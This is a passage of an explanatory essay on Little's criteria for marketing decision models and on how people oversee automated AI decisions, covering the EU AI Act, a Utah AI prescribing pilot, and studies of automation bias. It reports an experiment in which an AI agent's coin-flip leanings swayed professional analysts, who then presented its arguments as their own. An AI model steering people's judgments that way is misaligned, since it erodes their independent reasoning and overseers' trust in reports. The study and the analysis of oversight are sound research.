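Models that divide a fixed total also tolerate some errors that would mislead a manager setting the size of a budget. Suppose the salesman with three accounts overestimates the gain from every call by half. Four calls on B then appear to add $28,500 instead of $19,000, but the gains from A and C are inflated in the same proportion, so the best schedule for six calls doesn't change. If Groovy's manager overestimates the effect of advertising by half, nothing cancels the error, and ADBUDG may tell him to spend too much. (The salesman would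 still go wrong if he overestimated B alone.)

Differences between the tasks therefore probably explain the conflict better than the general merits of judgment do. Chakravarti's participants had little information and had to infer a curve beyond the range they had seen. Carry-over made it harder to learn from results, because each period's sales also reflected earlier advertising. The United salesmen, by contrast, knew their accounts and were dividing a fixed amount of time.

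Chance is a less convincing explanation. With only ten pairs, the United result could owe a lot to luck, but McIntyre's larger experiment found an effect in the same direction. Lodish's interest in CALLPLAN can't explain McIntyre's result either, since McIntyre had not built the program. Still, the favourable and unfavourable views of these models rest on only a handful of studies, which differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure which difference mattered.

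Experiments on other kinds of decision support also had mixed results. Lilien and colleagues cite a 1988 review by Sharda and colleagues that covered eleven studies. Performance with support was better in six studies, no different in four and worse in one.

### Accurate models and unimpressed users

Most of these experiments compared having a model with not having one. *The impact of the quality of a marketing decision support system* (van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga, 1996) also varied how good the model was. In it, 120 master's students ran a company in MARKSTRAT, a simulated market with four computer-controlled competitors. In each of four periods, the students set prices, production and advertising for two brands, and decided how many salespeople to employ and where to use them.

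A third of the students had no model. The others could enter as many plans as they liked and see the predicted sales and profit for each. For half of them, the model's predictions were wrong by 3 percent on average, and for the rest by 23 percent, an error typical of forecasting methods at the time. Half of each group worked under time pressure. The table gives the average market share over the four periods.

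| | Ample time | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Model with 23% error | 21.3% | 20.4% |
| Model with 3% error | 26.0% | 21.6% |

Both models helped, and the more accurate one helped more. Its advantage over the other shrank from 4.7 points to 1.2 under time pressure, but this change was not statistically significant. Model users also received more information about the market than the control group, which may explain some of their advantage.

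The students did not seem to notice how good their model was. Those with the accurate model were no more confident in their decisions than those with the poor model or no model. They did not rate their model as more useful either. Each student saw only one system and had nothing to compare it with. Van Bruggen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that users might have been more confident if the models had not been black boxes, because they would have learned how the market reacts.

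Asking what-if questions can make people more confident than their performance justifies. Lilien and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Davis and Kottemann in which people planned production with a model that let them try out changes. They perceived differences in performance where there were none and missed large ones. Davis and Kottemann called this an illusion of control. A salesman who enjoys controlling CALLPLAN may therefore be a poor judge of whether it helps him.

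### Two real decisions, repeated by students

Lilien and colleagues gave 112 first-year MBA students, working in pairs, two decisions that companies had made with models. One was the Syntex sales force decision. In the other, ABB Electric, a transformer maker, had to choose 20 of 88 customers for extra marketing. Every team had the same data in an Excel spreadsheet, and half the teams in each case also had the company's model. This is a stricter test than comparing a model with nothing, because the teams without the model could still do their own calculations.

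Both cases included a tempting starting point. In the ABB case, a sales manager recommended the 20 largest customers. In the Syntex case, the plan was to keep adding salespeople at the usual rate and divide them among products as before. People often adjust too little from such a starting point, which psychologists call anchoring. A 1998 study by van Bruggen and colleagues, also set in MARKSTRAT, had found that people with a model were less prone to anchoring.

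The Syntex model recommended a sales force size, showed how to divide the sales force and predicted the profit. The ABB model only estimated how likely each customer was to buy from each of four suppliers. The students had to decide how to use those probabilities, though the case described a consultant's idea of targeting customers who were undecided between ABB and a competitor. The table gives the average estimated results.

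| | ABB, added sales | Syntex, profit |
|---|---|---|
| Following the starting point | $4.9 million | $241.1 million |
| Teams without the model | $3.2 million | $252.9 million |
| Teams with the model | $5.1 million | $267.6 million |
| Best possible | $6.9 million | $276.4 million |

In the Syntex case, the model helped teams make better decisions. They added 270 salespeople on average, compared with 175 for teams without it and 315 in the best plan. They also assigned more of the sales force to Naprosyn, the drug that responded most to extra selling.

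The ABB teams without the model would have done better to follow the sales manager. They replaced about 11 of the 20 largest customers with smaller ones who were no easier to persuade, so their lists had only about six undecided customers, no more than his. Teams with the model listed almost 13. Moving away from an anchor therefore helps only if the decision-maker can identify better choices.

These figures favour the models because the scoring relied on the models' own calculations. Lilien and colleagues scored the Syntex plans with the same response functions that the Syntex model optimized, so a team that followed the model exactly would automatically get the top score. For ABB, they used the model's probabilities to identify undecided customers. They defend this scoring by arguing that actual results at both companies had supported the models. At ABB, for example, sales rose by 18 and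 12 percent in two districts that used the model and fell by 10 percent in a territory that did not. This is some evidence for the ABB model, but the areas may have differed in other ways.

The students' opinions matched their results only loosely. In the Syntex case, teams with the model were more satisfied with their decisions and rated the software as more useful. In the ABB case, neither measure showed a clear difference, although the model had raised estimated sales by more than half. ABB students with the model reported learning slightly less, though this result was weak. The published version, *DSS effectiveness in marketing resource allocation decisions* (2004), likewise concludes that good models improve decisions but do not necessarily improve what users think of them.

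Three senior academics then rated the written recommendations without knowing which teams had used a model, and they could not tell the difference. Report length was the best predictor of their ratings. In the Syntex case, teams with the model tended to write shorter reports, so they probably received less credit for their better decisions. A senior manager who sees only a proposal and its justification is in much the same position as these judges, so Groovy's manager might be more persuasive with ten pages of argument than with a good model.

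This matters for Little's original complaint that managers practically never used models. If users and their superiors can't recognize a good model, managers may reject one that meets his criteria or adopt a bad one. In *Marketing Decision Making and Decision Support*, van Bruggen and Wierenga (2009) observed that companies used systems extensively to look up what had happened, but used their more advanced functions, such as predicting the effect of a change, much less.

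### Feedback that changes the user's thinking

Lilien and colleagues suspected that students valued the Syntex model more because it predicted the profit from each plan, but the two cases differed in many other ways. In *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006) tested the effect of feedback by varying it within a single model.

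They recruited 81 MBA students to act as the fundraising manager of a charity and analysed the results for 72, leaving out nine whose first ratings followed no clear pattern. Each student rated 20 past donors from 0 to 100 on how worthwhile it would be to send them a letter. The program used regression to infer how much weight the student gave to four factors: how recently and how often a person had donated, the usual amount, and the donor's age. It then applied those weights to a database of 200,000 donors. A letter cost $2 and a donation brought in $20, so it was worth writing to anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of donating.

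The students could revise their ratings over ten rounds, and all of them saw the revenue predicted from their latest ratings. Some also saw the highest revenue they could have achieved. Others learned how their weights were wrong, for example that they were greatly overestimating the importance of frequency. A further group received both kinds of feedback.

To test what the students had learned, Kayande and colleagues then removed the model and asked them to rate 20 new donors. They measured how far each student's weights were from the correct ones, counting errors on important factors more heavily. Since the start, this distance had fallen by an average of 12.5 points for students who received both kinds of feedback, 5.3 for those who saw only the highest possible revenue, and 5.4 for those who received only corrections.

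Kayande and colleagues' explanation is that people need both a reason to try and guidance on what to change. Seeing the possible revenue made students try harder but did not show them what they were doing wrong. Corrections gave them guidance but slightly reduced their effort, perhaps because students could follow the instructions without working out the reasons.

Students who learned more were also more willing to recommend the model. Each point of lasting improvement raised their willingness to recommend it by an estimated 0.045 on a five-point scale, so the extra seven points from combining the two kinds of feedback would raise it by about 0.3. Improvements that disappeared once students no longer had the model had no detectable effect on this rating, and neither did how much money a student earned.

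This is firmer evidence than Little had for his belief that a good model updates the user's intuition. Kayande and colleagues also cite a case from the timber industry, where foremen decided how to cut tree stems. A simulator showed them the results of their old instructions, then let them recut the same stems under new ones and try their own ideas. The foremen readily accepted the new instructions, although few could have followed the mathematics behind them.

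However, the charity model's weights were correct, so students who moved closer to the model became more accurate. If the weights had been wrong, the same feedback would have taught the students the model's errors and might have made them like it more. For example, feedback from the pneumonia model in Caruana's work could have led a doctor to believe wrongly that asthma protects patients. A company should therefore check a model against actual results before using feedback to make managers' judgments more like the model's.

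### Which criteria the tests varied

None of these studies tested the six criteria one at a time. At United, some salesmen had CALLPLAN and others did not, so any benefit could have come from its simple structure, the control it gave salesmen, the customer knowledge it let them include, or just a better search for the best schedule. The same is true of the experiments by Chakravarti and colleagues and by McIntyre. van Bruggen and colleagues varied accuracy, which is not one of Little's criteria. Both of their models were black boxes, yet they improved decisions.

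Kayande and colleagues came closest to isolating a criterion, because they studied feedback, which is part of ease of communication. Lilien and colleagues compared a model that let users try out alternatives with one that did not, but they used each for a different decision, so the effect of control cannot be separated from the effect of the decision. No study here compared versions of one model that differed only in simplicity, robustness, ease of control, adaptiveness or completeness. The apartment-price and forecast-adjustment experiments varied simplicity and control separately, but not with managers using a model of their own business.

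A field test of a single criterion would have to be much larger than the United trial. A company might want to test whether salesmen sell more with a version of CALLPLAN they can adjust than with one that just issues a schedule. If adjustability accounted for half of the 8.1 percent gain, and pairs of salesmen varied as much as they did at United, the company would need about 55 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing all six criteria this way would take more than 600 salesmen. Laboratory tests are cheaper. An experimenter could give every participant the same ADBUDG curve and ask half of them to adjust it by entering market shares and the other half by entering d and g. Any difference in their decisions would come from the language of the inputs.

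## Applying the criteria to AI systems that decide automatically

In all of these tests, a person made the final decision. A United salesman could disregard CALLPLAN's schedule and visit his largest customer. In an automated decision system, the output takes effect without a person deciding each case. For example, an online shop's software sets a price and the customer sees it a moment later. Little's criteria describe a model that a manager would be willing to use, so it isn't obvious that they matter when no manager consults the model.

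### The case for keeping the criteria

Feinberg and colleagues argue that the criteria still matter for these systems, because a machine-learning system is a model that people build from data, for a purpose, to approximate reality. They point out that automated auctions already drive many marketing actions almost instantly, and they apply Little's principles to the decision rules behind those auctions. They argue that the principles also apply to large language models. To follow them, builders would start from users' needs, add complexity only where it is justified, and check the system against the criteria at every stage of development.

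They make their argument in a short tribute to Little and do not test it. A criterion applies to a language model only if Little's reason for it also applies, so the shared word "model" is not enough. An order for infinite leaflets is absurd whoever places it, so an automated system needs robustness at least as much as ADBUDG does. The same goes for completeness and adaptiveness. But Little wanted simplicity, ease of control and ease of communication largely because a manager would otherwise reject the model or learn nothing from it. Without that manager, these three criteria need another justification, such as that someone must be able to find out why the system went wrong.

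### Fisher's case for black boxes

Marshall Fisher told Little in an email that he had found managers needed simple, transparent models, but automated systems could run as black boxes once validated. If he is right, simplifying an automated system for a manager who isn't involved in its decisions may reduce its accuracy without any benefit.

Little replied that complex models can gain managers' trust if people demonstrate often enough that the models are valid. He still thought that simplicity, robustness, completeness and ease of use, as the user perceives them, "should not be surrendered easily".

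Fisher's argument depends on whether a company can validate the system. If a system makes n decisions without a serious error, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its serious error rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 such decisions to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. A system that sets reorder points for millions of items can reach that number quickly, and a shop soon notices when it runs out of stock. A company that sets one advertising budget a year would need 3,000 years. A lender makes enough decisions, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

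Validation also covers only conditions like those tested. Fisher's argument is therefore strong for frequent, low-cost decisions with visible results in a steady market, and much weaker elsewhere.

### Little's forecast of automation

Little had already predicted that automation would spread. *From Decision Support to Decision Automation* (Bucklin, Lehmann and Little, 1998) argued that companies could later automate the decisions that models then supported. One reason was the number of decisions. Managers at Ocean Spray, a cranberry company, handled 15,914 items in 429 areas, which made up to 6.8 million combinations, each with its own price and promotions.

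Bucklin and colleagues also expected models to make better decisions than managers who had the same information. A model can process more of that information and applies the same rule every time, whereas managers often react to chance events. Where a manager has information the model lacks, they recommended combining model and manager. The table gives the degree of automation they expected.

| | Stable market | Growing or declining market | Turbulent market |
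|---|---|---|---|
| Existing product | Full | Substantial | Partial |
| Extension of a product | Substantial | Partial | Limited |
| Innovation | Partial | Limited | Little |

They made one exception even for existing products in stable markets, which was writing the advertisement itself. Language models now do that too.

Groovy is an existing product in what looks like a stable market, so its manager would mostly supervise and update the system. Bucklin and colleagues compared such managers to the pilots of a Boeing 777, who make minor course changes but are available if conditions turn turbulent. This works only if someone notices that the market has changed. Until then, an automated ADBUDG would keep setting budgets from its old curve. Pilots also practise emergencies in simulators, whereas a manager who has to intervene may not have set a budget for years.

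In 2004, Little called this trend "creeping automation". He expected companies to automate tasks such as weekly promotions and rebates, with managers reviewing them periodically. He did not specify how often managers should review them or what they should look for.

### Models that users call data

Some automation is hard to see, such as the "imbedded" models that Little described, which data companies use to turn supermarket records into measures such as the extra sales from a promotion. Managers tended not to realise that the models were there, and called the results "data".

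Suppose a shop puts up a display of Groovy for a week, without cutting the price, and sells 1,000 jars. Only that figure is measured. The data company's model estimates that the shop would have sold 700 jars anyway, so the company reports 300 extra jars. At a contribution of $0.68 each, those jars bring in $204, and if the display cost $150, it seems to have made $54. But perhaps 120 of the jars went to people who were stocking up and will buy less next month. In that case the display added only 180 jars, worth $122, and lost $28.

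Bucklin and colleagues warned that widely used tools for evaluating promotions did not separate extra sales from sales that would otherwise have happened in later weeks. The tools therefore worked for a company that wanted higher sales now, but not for one that wanted the most profit.

Little wondered whether it is really bad that managers use models without knowing it. It may not do much harm if somebody else tests the model. It is more worrying when another program uses the 300 jars to schedule next year's displays, because nobody may ever look at the estimate of 700.

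Software can also influence a decision by selecting what the manager sees. In 1970, a manager could leaf through the standard market report of 50 to 100 pages. After the data had grown about a thousandfold, Little and colleagues built CoverStory, a program that searched Ocean Spray's supermarket data for important changes and summarised them. The manager still made every decision, but he couldn't respond to a change the program missed unless he found it some other way.

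### What changes when the model acts

Four differences separate these systems from the models Little had in mind.

MEDIAC's users learned from a surprising schedule because they had prepared the estimates behind it and could ask which of them had caused the surprise. The operator of an AI system that decides automatically has not supplied the inputs, and so has no expectation to compare with the result.

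Cases also arrive too fast for people to examine each one. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If a system makes a million decisions a day, checking them all would take more than 4,000 reviewers.

Automated decisions usually affect people other than the system's user. Groovy's manager has a reason to want an accurate model, because his own results suffer if he sets a bad budget. A lender's model mainly affects applicants, who may not know that it exists. The model can suit the lender well and still treat some applicants badly, so it is no longer enough to check that the model fits the user's thinking.

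Finally, even the people who built the system may not understand it. A product manager can follow ADBUDG's one curve and few multiplications, but the builders of a large neural network can print all its parameters and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

### The six criteria in an automated system

The table sets out what each criterion would require, mostly with methods that companies can use now.

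| Criterion | What the system needs | What can provide it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A purpose and limits that the supervisor can state | A short list of permitted actions; a readable model where it is accurate enough | Often, an understanding of individual results |
| Robust | No seriously harmful action, even on unusual inputs | Caps, monotonicity constraints, stress tests | A person who questions a strange answer before it takes effect |
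| Easy to control | Settings with known effects, and a way to stop | Adjustable thresholds, trial runs on past cases, gradual release | The chance to steer each case |
| Adaptive | Early detection of change, and tested updates | Tracking, continuing experiments, records of each version | What a user learns by revising the model himself |
| Complete on important issues | Recognition of cases it can't handle | Referral to a person | Facts that a person would have added unasked |
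| Easy to communicate with | Explanations for supervisors and for the people affected | Reports, counterfactual explanations, appeals | Question and answer before the decision |

When a system decides automatically, the simplicity criterion applies mainly to the limits on its decisions rather than to its calculation. A supervisor who can't follow how a network reads a photograph can still know that it may choose only among five treatments. But builders shouldn't give up on a readable model just because nobody will consult it case by case. For data in tables, readable models are often about as accurate as complicated ones, and they make it much easier to find a fault like the asthma pattern before the system acts on it.

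Completeness suffers most when a system decides automatically. When Groovy's manager knew about a promotion, he could enter an index for it in the model. An automated system can refer a case to a person when an answer is missing or a photograph is blurred, but not when the missing fact is one its builders never thought to ask about, because the case then looks ordinary.

Robustness, by contrast, may be easier to justify in an automated system. A cap on a manager's model may stop him from exploring an unusual plan that would have worked. With a cap, an automated system can instead send such a plan to him for approval, so the company doesn't have to choose between allowing and forbidding it.

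### Control of one decision and control of the policy

Little's manager chose one budget at a time, so controlling the model and controlling the decision were nearly the same. They are different in an automated system, where a person can override a single decision or change the thresholds, limits or scope of the policy, which is the rule that produces all the decisions.

The lender in the earlier example approves applicants who score at least six. If a loan officer learns that an applicant with a score of five has just started a better-paid job and overrides the refusal, this helps one person. Lowering the threshold to five would change the result for everyone with that score, perhaps 1,200 people a month.

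The officer has to know about the individual applicant, while the person who sets the threshold has to know how the whole group affected by it would behave. Suppose a lower threshold would approve 1,200 more loans a month, and that a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $4,000. The additional loans would earn $60,000 a month if 10 percent of them defaulted, but lose $48,000 if 12 percent did.

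The lender can rerun last year's applications with the new threshold and count the extra approvals, much as ADBUDG reruns a series of budgets. But its records don't show how many of those applicants would have defaulted, because it refused them all. It could approve some of them at random to find out, as Little's adaptive system deliberately spent the wrong amount in a few markets. Approving 100 would be too few, since the standard error of their default rate would be about 3 percentage points.

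Overrides can also help improve the policy. If officers reverse 40 refusals because the missed payment was ten years old, the score should probably take the payment's date into account. If the lender only corrects individual cases, it will lend to applicants who complain and refuse identical applicants who don't.

Little's advance limit on changes to the promotion budget was already a form of policy control. A company can take its time setting such a limit, while someone deciding whether to override a single decision may have only seconds.

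### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) turns some of these ideas into law. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. Providers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
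- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar

Article 14's requirements to understand the system and interpret its output resemble Little's simplicity and ease of communication, but are less demanding. A supervisor might learn a neural network's capacities and limitations from test results without knowing how it works. Overriding an output controls one decision, while stopping the system is the crudest way to control the policy. Stopping it also requires a fallback, because delivery vans still need routes the next morning. Article 14 does not list the power to adjust a threshold, although "intervene" could include it.

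Little was addressing the problem of managers who ignored models, and none of his criteria concerned over-reliance. Article 14 covers oversight but doesn't require a system to be robust or accurate, which Article 15 covers.

Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the law requires that people be able to step in, but the apartment-price experiments suggest that they may not notice when they should.

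These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), an adult who pays $4.99 a month fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

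Much of the system's simplicity and robustness comes from its limits. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, offers no oral drugs and doesn't cover severe acne. These limits rule out the most dangerous prescriptions, however badly the system reads a photograph, but it could still make a plausible mistake, such as prescribing an acne cream for a different skin condition.

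Completeness depends on what the questionnaire and the scan record. A dermatologist who notices something odd can ask another question or examine the rest of the skin. Nolla's patients can message a doctor at any time, but they have to know that something is worth mentioning.

Human control loosens in stages, and accounts of the details differ:

| Stage | ABC News, quoting the company | ASCO AI in Oncology |
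|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription | A physician approves each prescription |
| Next stage, up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews cases afterwards, daily |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | A physician reviews a sample weekly |

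On either account, physicians control individual decisions at first and mainly the policy later. Once the system issues prescriptions directly, a reviewer can still correct a mistake, but the patient may already have started treatment. This risk is more acceptable for an acne cream, which the patient can stop using, than for an irreversible decision.

To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first 100 patients provide only limited evidence on the first two requirements. If none of them has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. If physicians would agree with only 93 percent of the system's prescriptions in the long run, the system would still have a 29 percent chance of reaching 95 out of 100.

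Nolla, which sells the service, offers two other figures as evidence. Its chief medical advisor told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases.

An average can also hide a consistent error. Suppose five of the first 100 patients have rosacea, which can look like acne, and the system prescribes acne treatment to all five. If the physicians correct those five and accept the rest, agreement is 95 percent, which meets the target, even though the system was wrong about every patient with rosacea. Nolla could catch this by grouping the disagreements by cause.

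Sampling in the final stage is better for controlling the policy than for protecting individual patients. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong. A 10 percent sample has only a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them. If a faulty update raises the number of wrong prescriptions to 50, the sample will almost certainly include some, and about five on average. Reviewing every side effect helps with errors that cause symptoms. For treatments that don't work, Nolla relies on weekly check-ins with patients and refers those who aren't improving to a clinician.

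The contract gives the people affected some protection. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for monitoring the system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. Nolla also can't change the approved pilot plan unless every party signs, so it can't relax its safeguards on its own. The state expressly does not endorse the technology.

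The agreement can waive only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves federal questions open, including whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

Researchers disagree about whether staged review is enough. Utah had already let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, considers such safeguards meaningful. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". Nolla's system goes further than Doctronic's because it chooses a patient's first treatment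 rather than continuing one a doctor chose.

State officials supervise Nolla largely through monthly reports that the company compiles. The director of the state's AI office told KSL that these include information such as the number of patients served and any outcomes observed. The agreement also lets the company share data with outside auditors the office has vetted. To detect a problem like the one with rosacea, officials will have to ask for results by diagnosis, because the combined results for all patients could still look excellent.

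## How well people supervise automated advice and decisions

The physicians who review Nolla's prescriptions protect patients only if they notice which prescriptions are wrong. Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to override a high-risk system, but they may do so at the wrong times.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice from a system, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. People also reject good advice, as many did in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues when they couldn't adjust the model's predictions. If a system recommends acne cream for a patient with rosacea and a doctor approves it, she might have made the same misdiagnosis on her own, so her approval isn't enough to establish automation bias. To measure the bias, experimenters need a comparison group that works without the advice.

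### What a human check is worth

Suppose a wholesaler's system places 1,000 orders a week, 900 of them right and 100 wrong. A buyer reviews them all. He corrects 40 of the wrong orders but makes 45 of the right ones wrong. The company ends up with 895 right orders, five fewer than without his review. The buyer may still believe his review helps, because he can name the 40 mistakes he caught and probably doesn't know about the 45 he made.

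The general rule is

change in right decisions = wrong decisions × share corrected − right decisions × share spoiled

For the buyer, this is 100 × 0.40 − 900 × 0.05 = −5.

A check becomes harder to justify as the system improves. If a new version gets 980 of 1,000 orders right and the buyer corrects and spoils orders at the same rates as before, he corrects 8 and spoils 49. For the check to break even, the share of wrong orders he corrects has to be nine times the share of right orders he spoils with the old version, and 49 times with the new one.

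Telling him to be more sceptical may not help. He might then correct 60 of the original 100 wrong orders but spoil 90 of the 900 right ones, leaving the company worse off than before. He needs to get better at telling wrong orders from right ones.

Counting orders also gives every mistake equal weight. If each mistake he corrects would have cost $1,000 and each one he introduces costs $100, his original review saves $40,000 and costs $4,500, plus his time. A company should therefore direct its reviewers to the decisions where a mistake by the system would be expensive.

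### When to ignore the advice

In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, first presented in 1989, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) made a similar calculation for a person who receives advice and then decides. In their example, the aid is right 70 percent of the time and the user alone is right 60 percent. If the user considers the advice and rejects it, he has less time left to solve the problem himself, so his accuracy falls to 40 percent.

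| What the user does | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 60% |
| Accepts half of the advice, at random | 55% |
| Accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong | 66% |
| Always accepts the advice | 70% |
| Uses the aid only when he expects to fail alone, and predicts this correctly 70% of the time | 74% |

A user who weighs each piece of advice but can't tell whether it is right does worse than he would without the aid. Some ability to tell right advice from wrong raises the result to 66 percent, which is better than the user alone but worse than the aid alone. On the same assumptions, he would have to accept 78 percent of the right advice and reject 78 percent of the wrong advice just to match the aid.

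A weaker aid can be more useful if its mistakes are easy to spot. If the aid is right 55 percent of the time, and the user accepts 90 percent of its right advice and 10 percent of its wrong advice, together they are right 68 percent of the time, more often than either alone.

The user in the last row of the table judges himself instead of the aid. This works in the example because his mistakes are unrelated to the aid's and deciding whether to use the aid takes no time.

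If the user in the third row also had enough time to keep his full 60 percent accuracy after rejecting advice, the joint result would rise from 66 to 74 percent. With the same time, the user who accepts advice at random would reach only 65 percent, still below the aid alone.

Lehner and colleagues suggest teaching users how the aid works, or having the aid flag cases where its advice is doubtful. They cite a 1987 experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of an expert system greatly improved performance. This finding supports Little's simplicity criterion better than the user's comfort does, because someone who knows how a model works may also know where it fails. Lehner and colleagues also question the popular idea of building aids that imitate human experts, since such an aid tends to fail on the same problems as its user.

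### Performance with AI and without it

The United Airlines trial compared salesmen who had CALLPLAN with salesmen who didn't. If a system could make the decisions alone, a company also needs to compare a person using the system with the system by itself.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

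Combining a person with an AI improved on the person's results when the person was the better of the two, but fell short of the AI's results when the AI was better. A person who outperforms the AI may find it easier to recognise bad advice. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when people had to make a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis, and did significantly better when people had to create something, such as a text.

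Most of those systems predate generative AI. The same researchers have since built an automated version of their review, which AI agents update as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. Much as in the earlier review, people with AI did better than people alone, here by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of those without it. But the combination did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone.

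The second figure is less certain. It comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The standard is also demanding, because the researchers identified the better performer from the results, while a company has to choose in advance. The experiments varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any one job. AI agents extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

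Still, newer models have not solved the problem, and Lehner's example suggests why. The user scored 60 percent alone and 66 percent with the aid, but the aid alone scored 70 percent. As systems get stronger, there will probably be more jobs in which a person with an aid does better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone.

Blattberg and Hoch found that averaging a manager's numerical forecast with a model's by a fixed rule beat either forecast alone. This seems to contradict the results above, but the fixed rule meant that nobody had to decide when to believe the model. In the newer review by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations also did better where the person and AI divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. The reviewers treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis, because the studies where this happened may have differed in other ways too.

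### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Often there is no right answer to check the advice against. Groovy's manager has to decide how many quarters of profit to count, and experts could defend more than one choice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much an AI agent affects such choices. All three were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agent was the company's own Claude Code.

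*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professionals who estimate causes and effects from data evaluated a farm advice programme for a fictional agricultural cooperative. Participants spent about an hour on the analysis, then recommended whether the cooperative should expand or end the programme. During the analysis they faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip, which participants didn't know about, determined which option the agent advising them would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

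Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. Many changed their minds to do so. When participants had already taken a side, the rate of switching differed by 53 percentage points depending on which option the agent favored.

The effect on the final recommendation is less clear. The agent also had a random lean on the recommendation, which shifted the results by 17 points, but this could have been chance. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

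Neither option was wrong, so this isn't automation bias in the strict sense. An analyst with no strong view loses little by taking a reasonable suggestion, especially when the client is fictional. The study also had no group advised by a human colleague, who might have been just as influential. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes.

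The participants' own accounts are more worrying. They correctly recalled most of what they had decided, and over half considered the recommendation more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. A reviewer reading such a justification would think an expert had reached the conclusion independently.

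Little wanted a model to extend the manager's thinking. MEDIAC's users supplied the estimates themselves, whereas these analysts received arguments for a position chosen by coin flip, and many adopted those arguments as their own. A company could guard against this by giving two analysts agents that favour different options, then comparing the analysts' recommendations.

### Explanations and answering first

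An explanation should help a supervisor if it makes wrong advice easier to tell from right advice, but it does harm if it makes all advice more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with a system about as accurate as they were.

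In the recent experiments, however, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from generative AI that explained its answers. The two findings are compatible, because if the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people accept every answer will raise their average score, even though they still miss its mistakes. Builders should therefore test explanations on cases where the system is wrong, as the apartment-price experiments did.

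Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs meant to make people think, one that delayed the advice and one that showed it only on request. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. They followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they still sometimes followed it. They also tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

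Supervisors who answer before seeing the advice have something to compare it with, as MEDIAC's users did. But they may then defend their answer against better advice, and in one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more accurate when they saw the model's forecast first. Answering first therefore suits cases where the supervisor knows something the system doesn't. It also takes time, so a company might require it only for a random sample of cases and use those to estimate how often the supervisor's independent answer differs from the system's.

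### Approving an agent's actions

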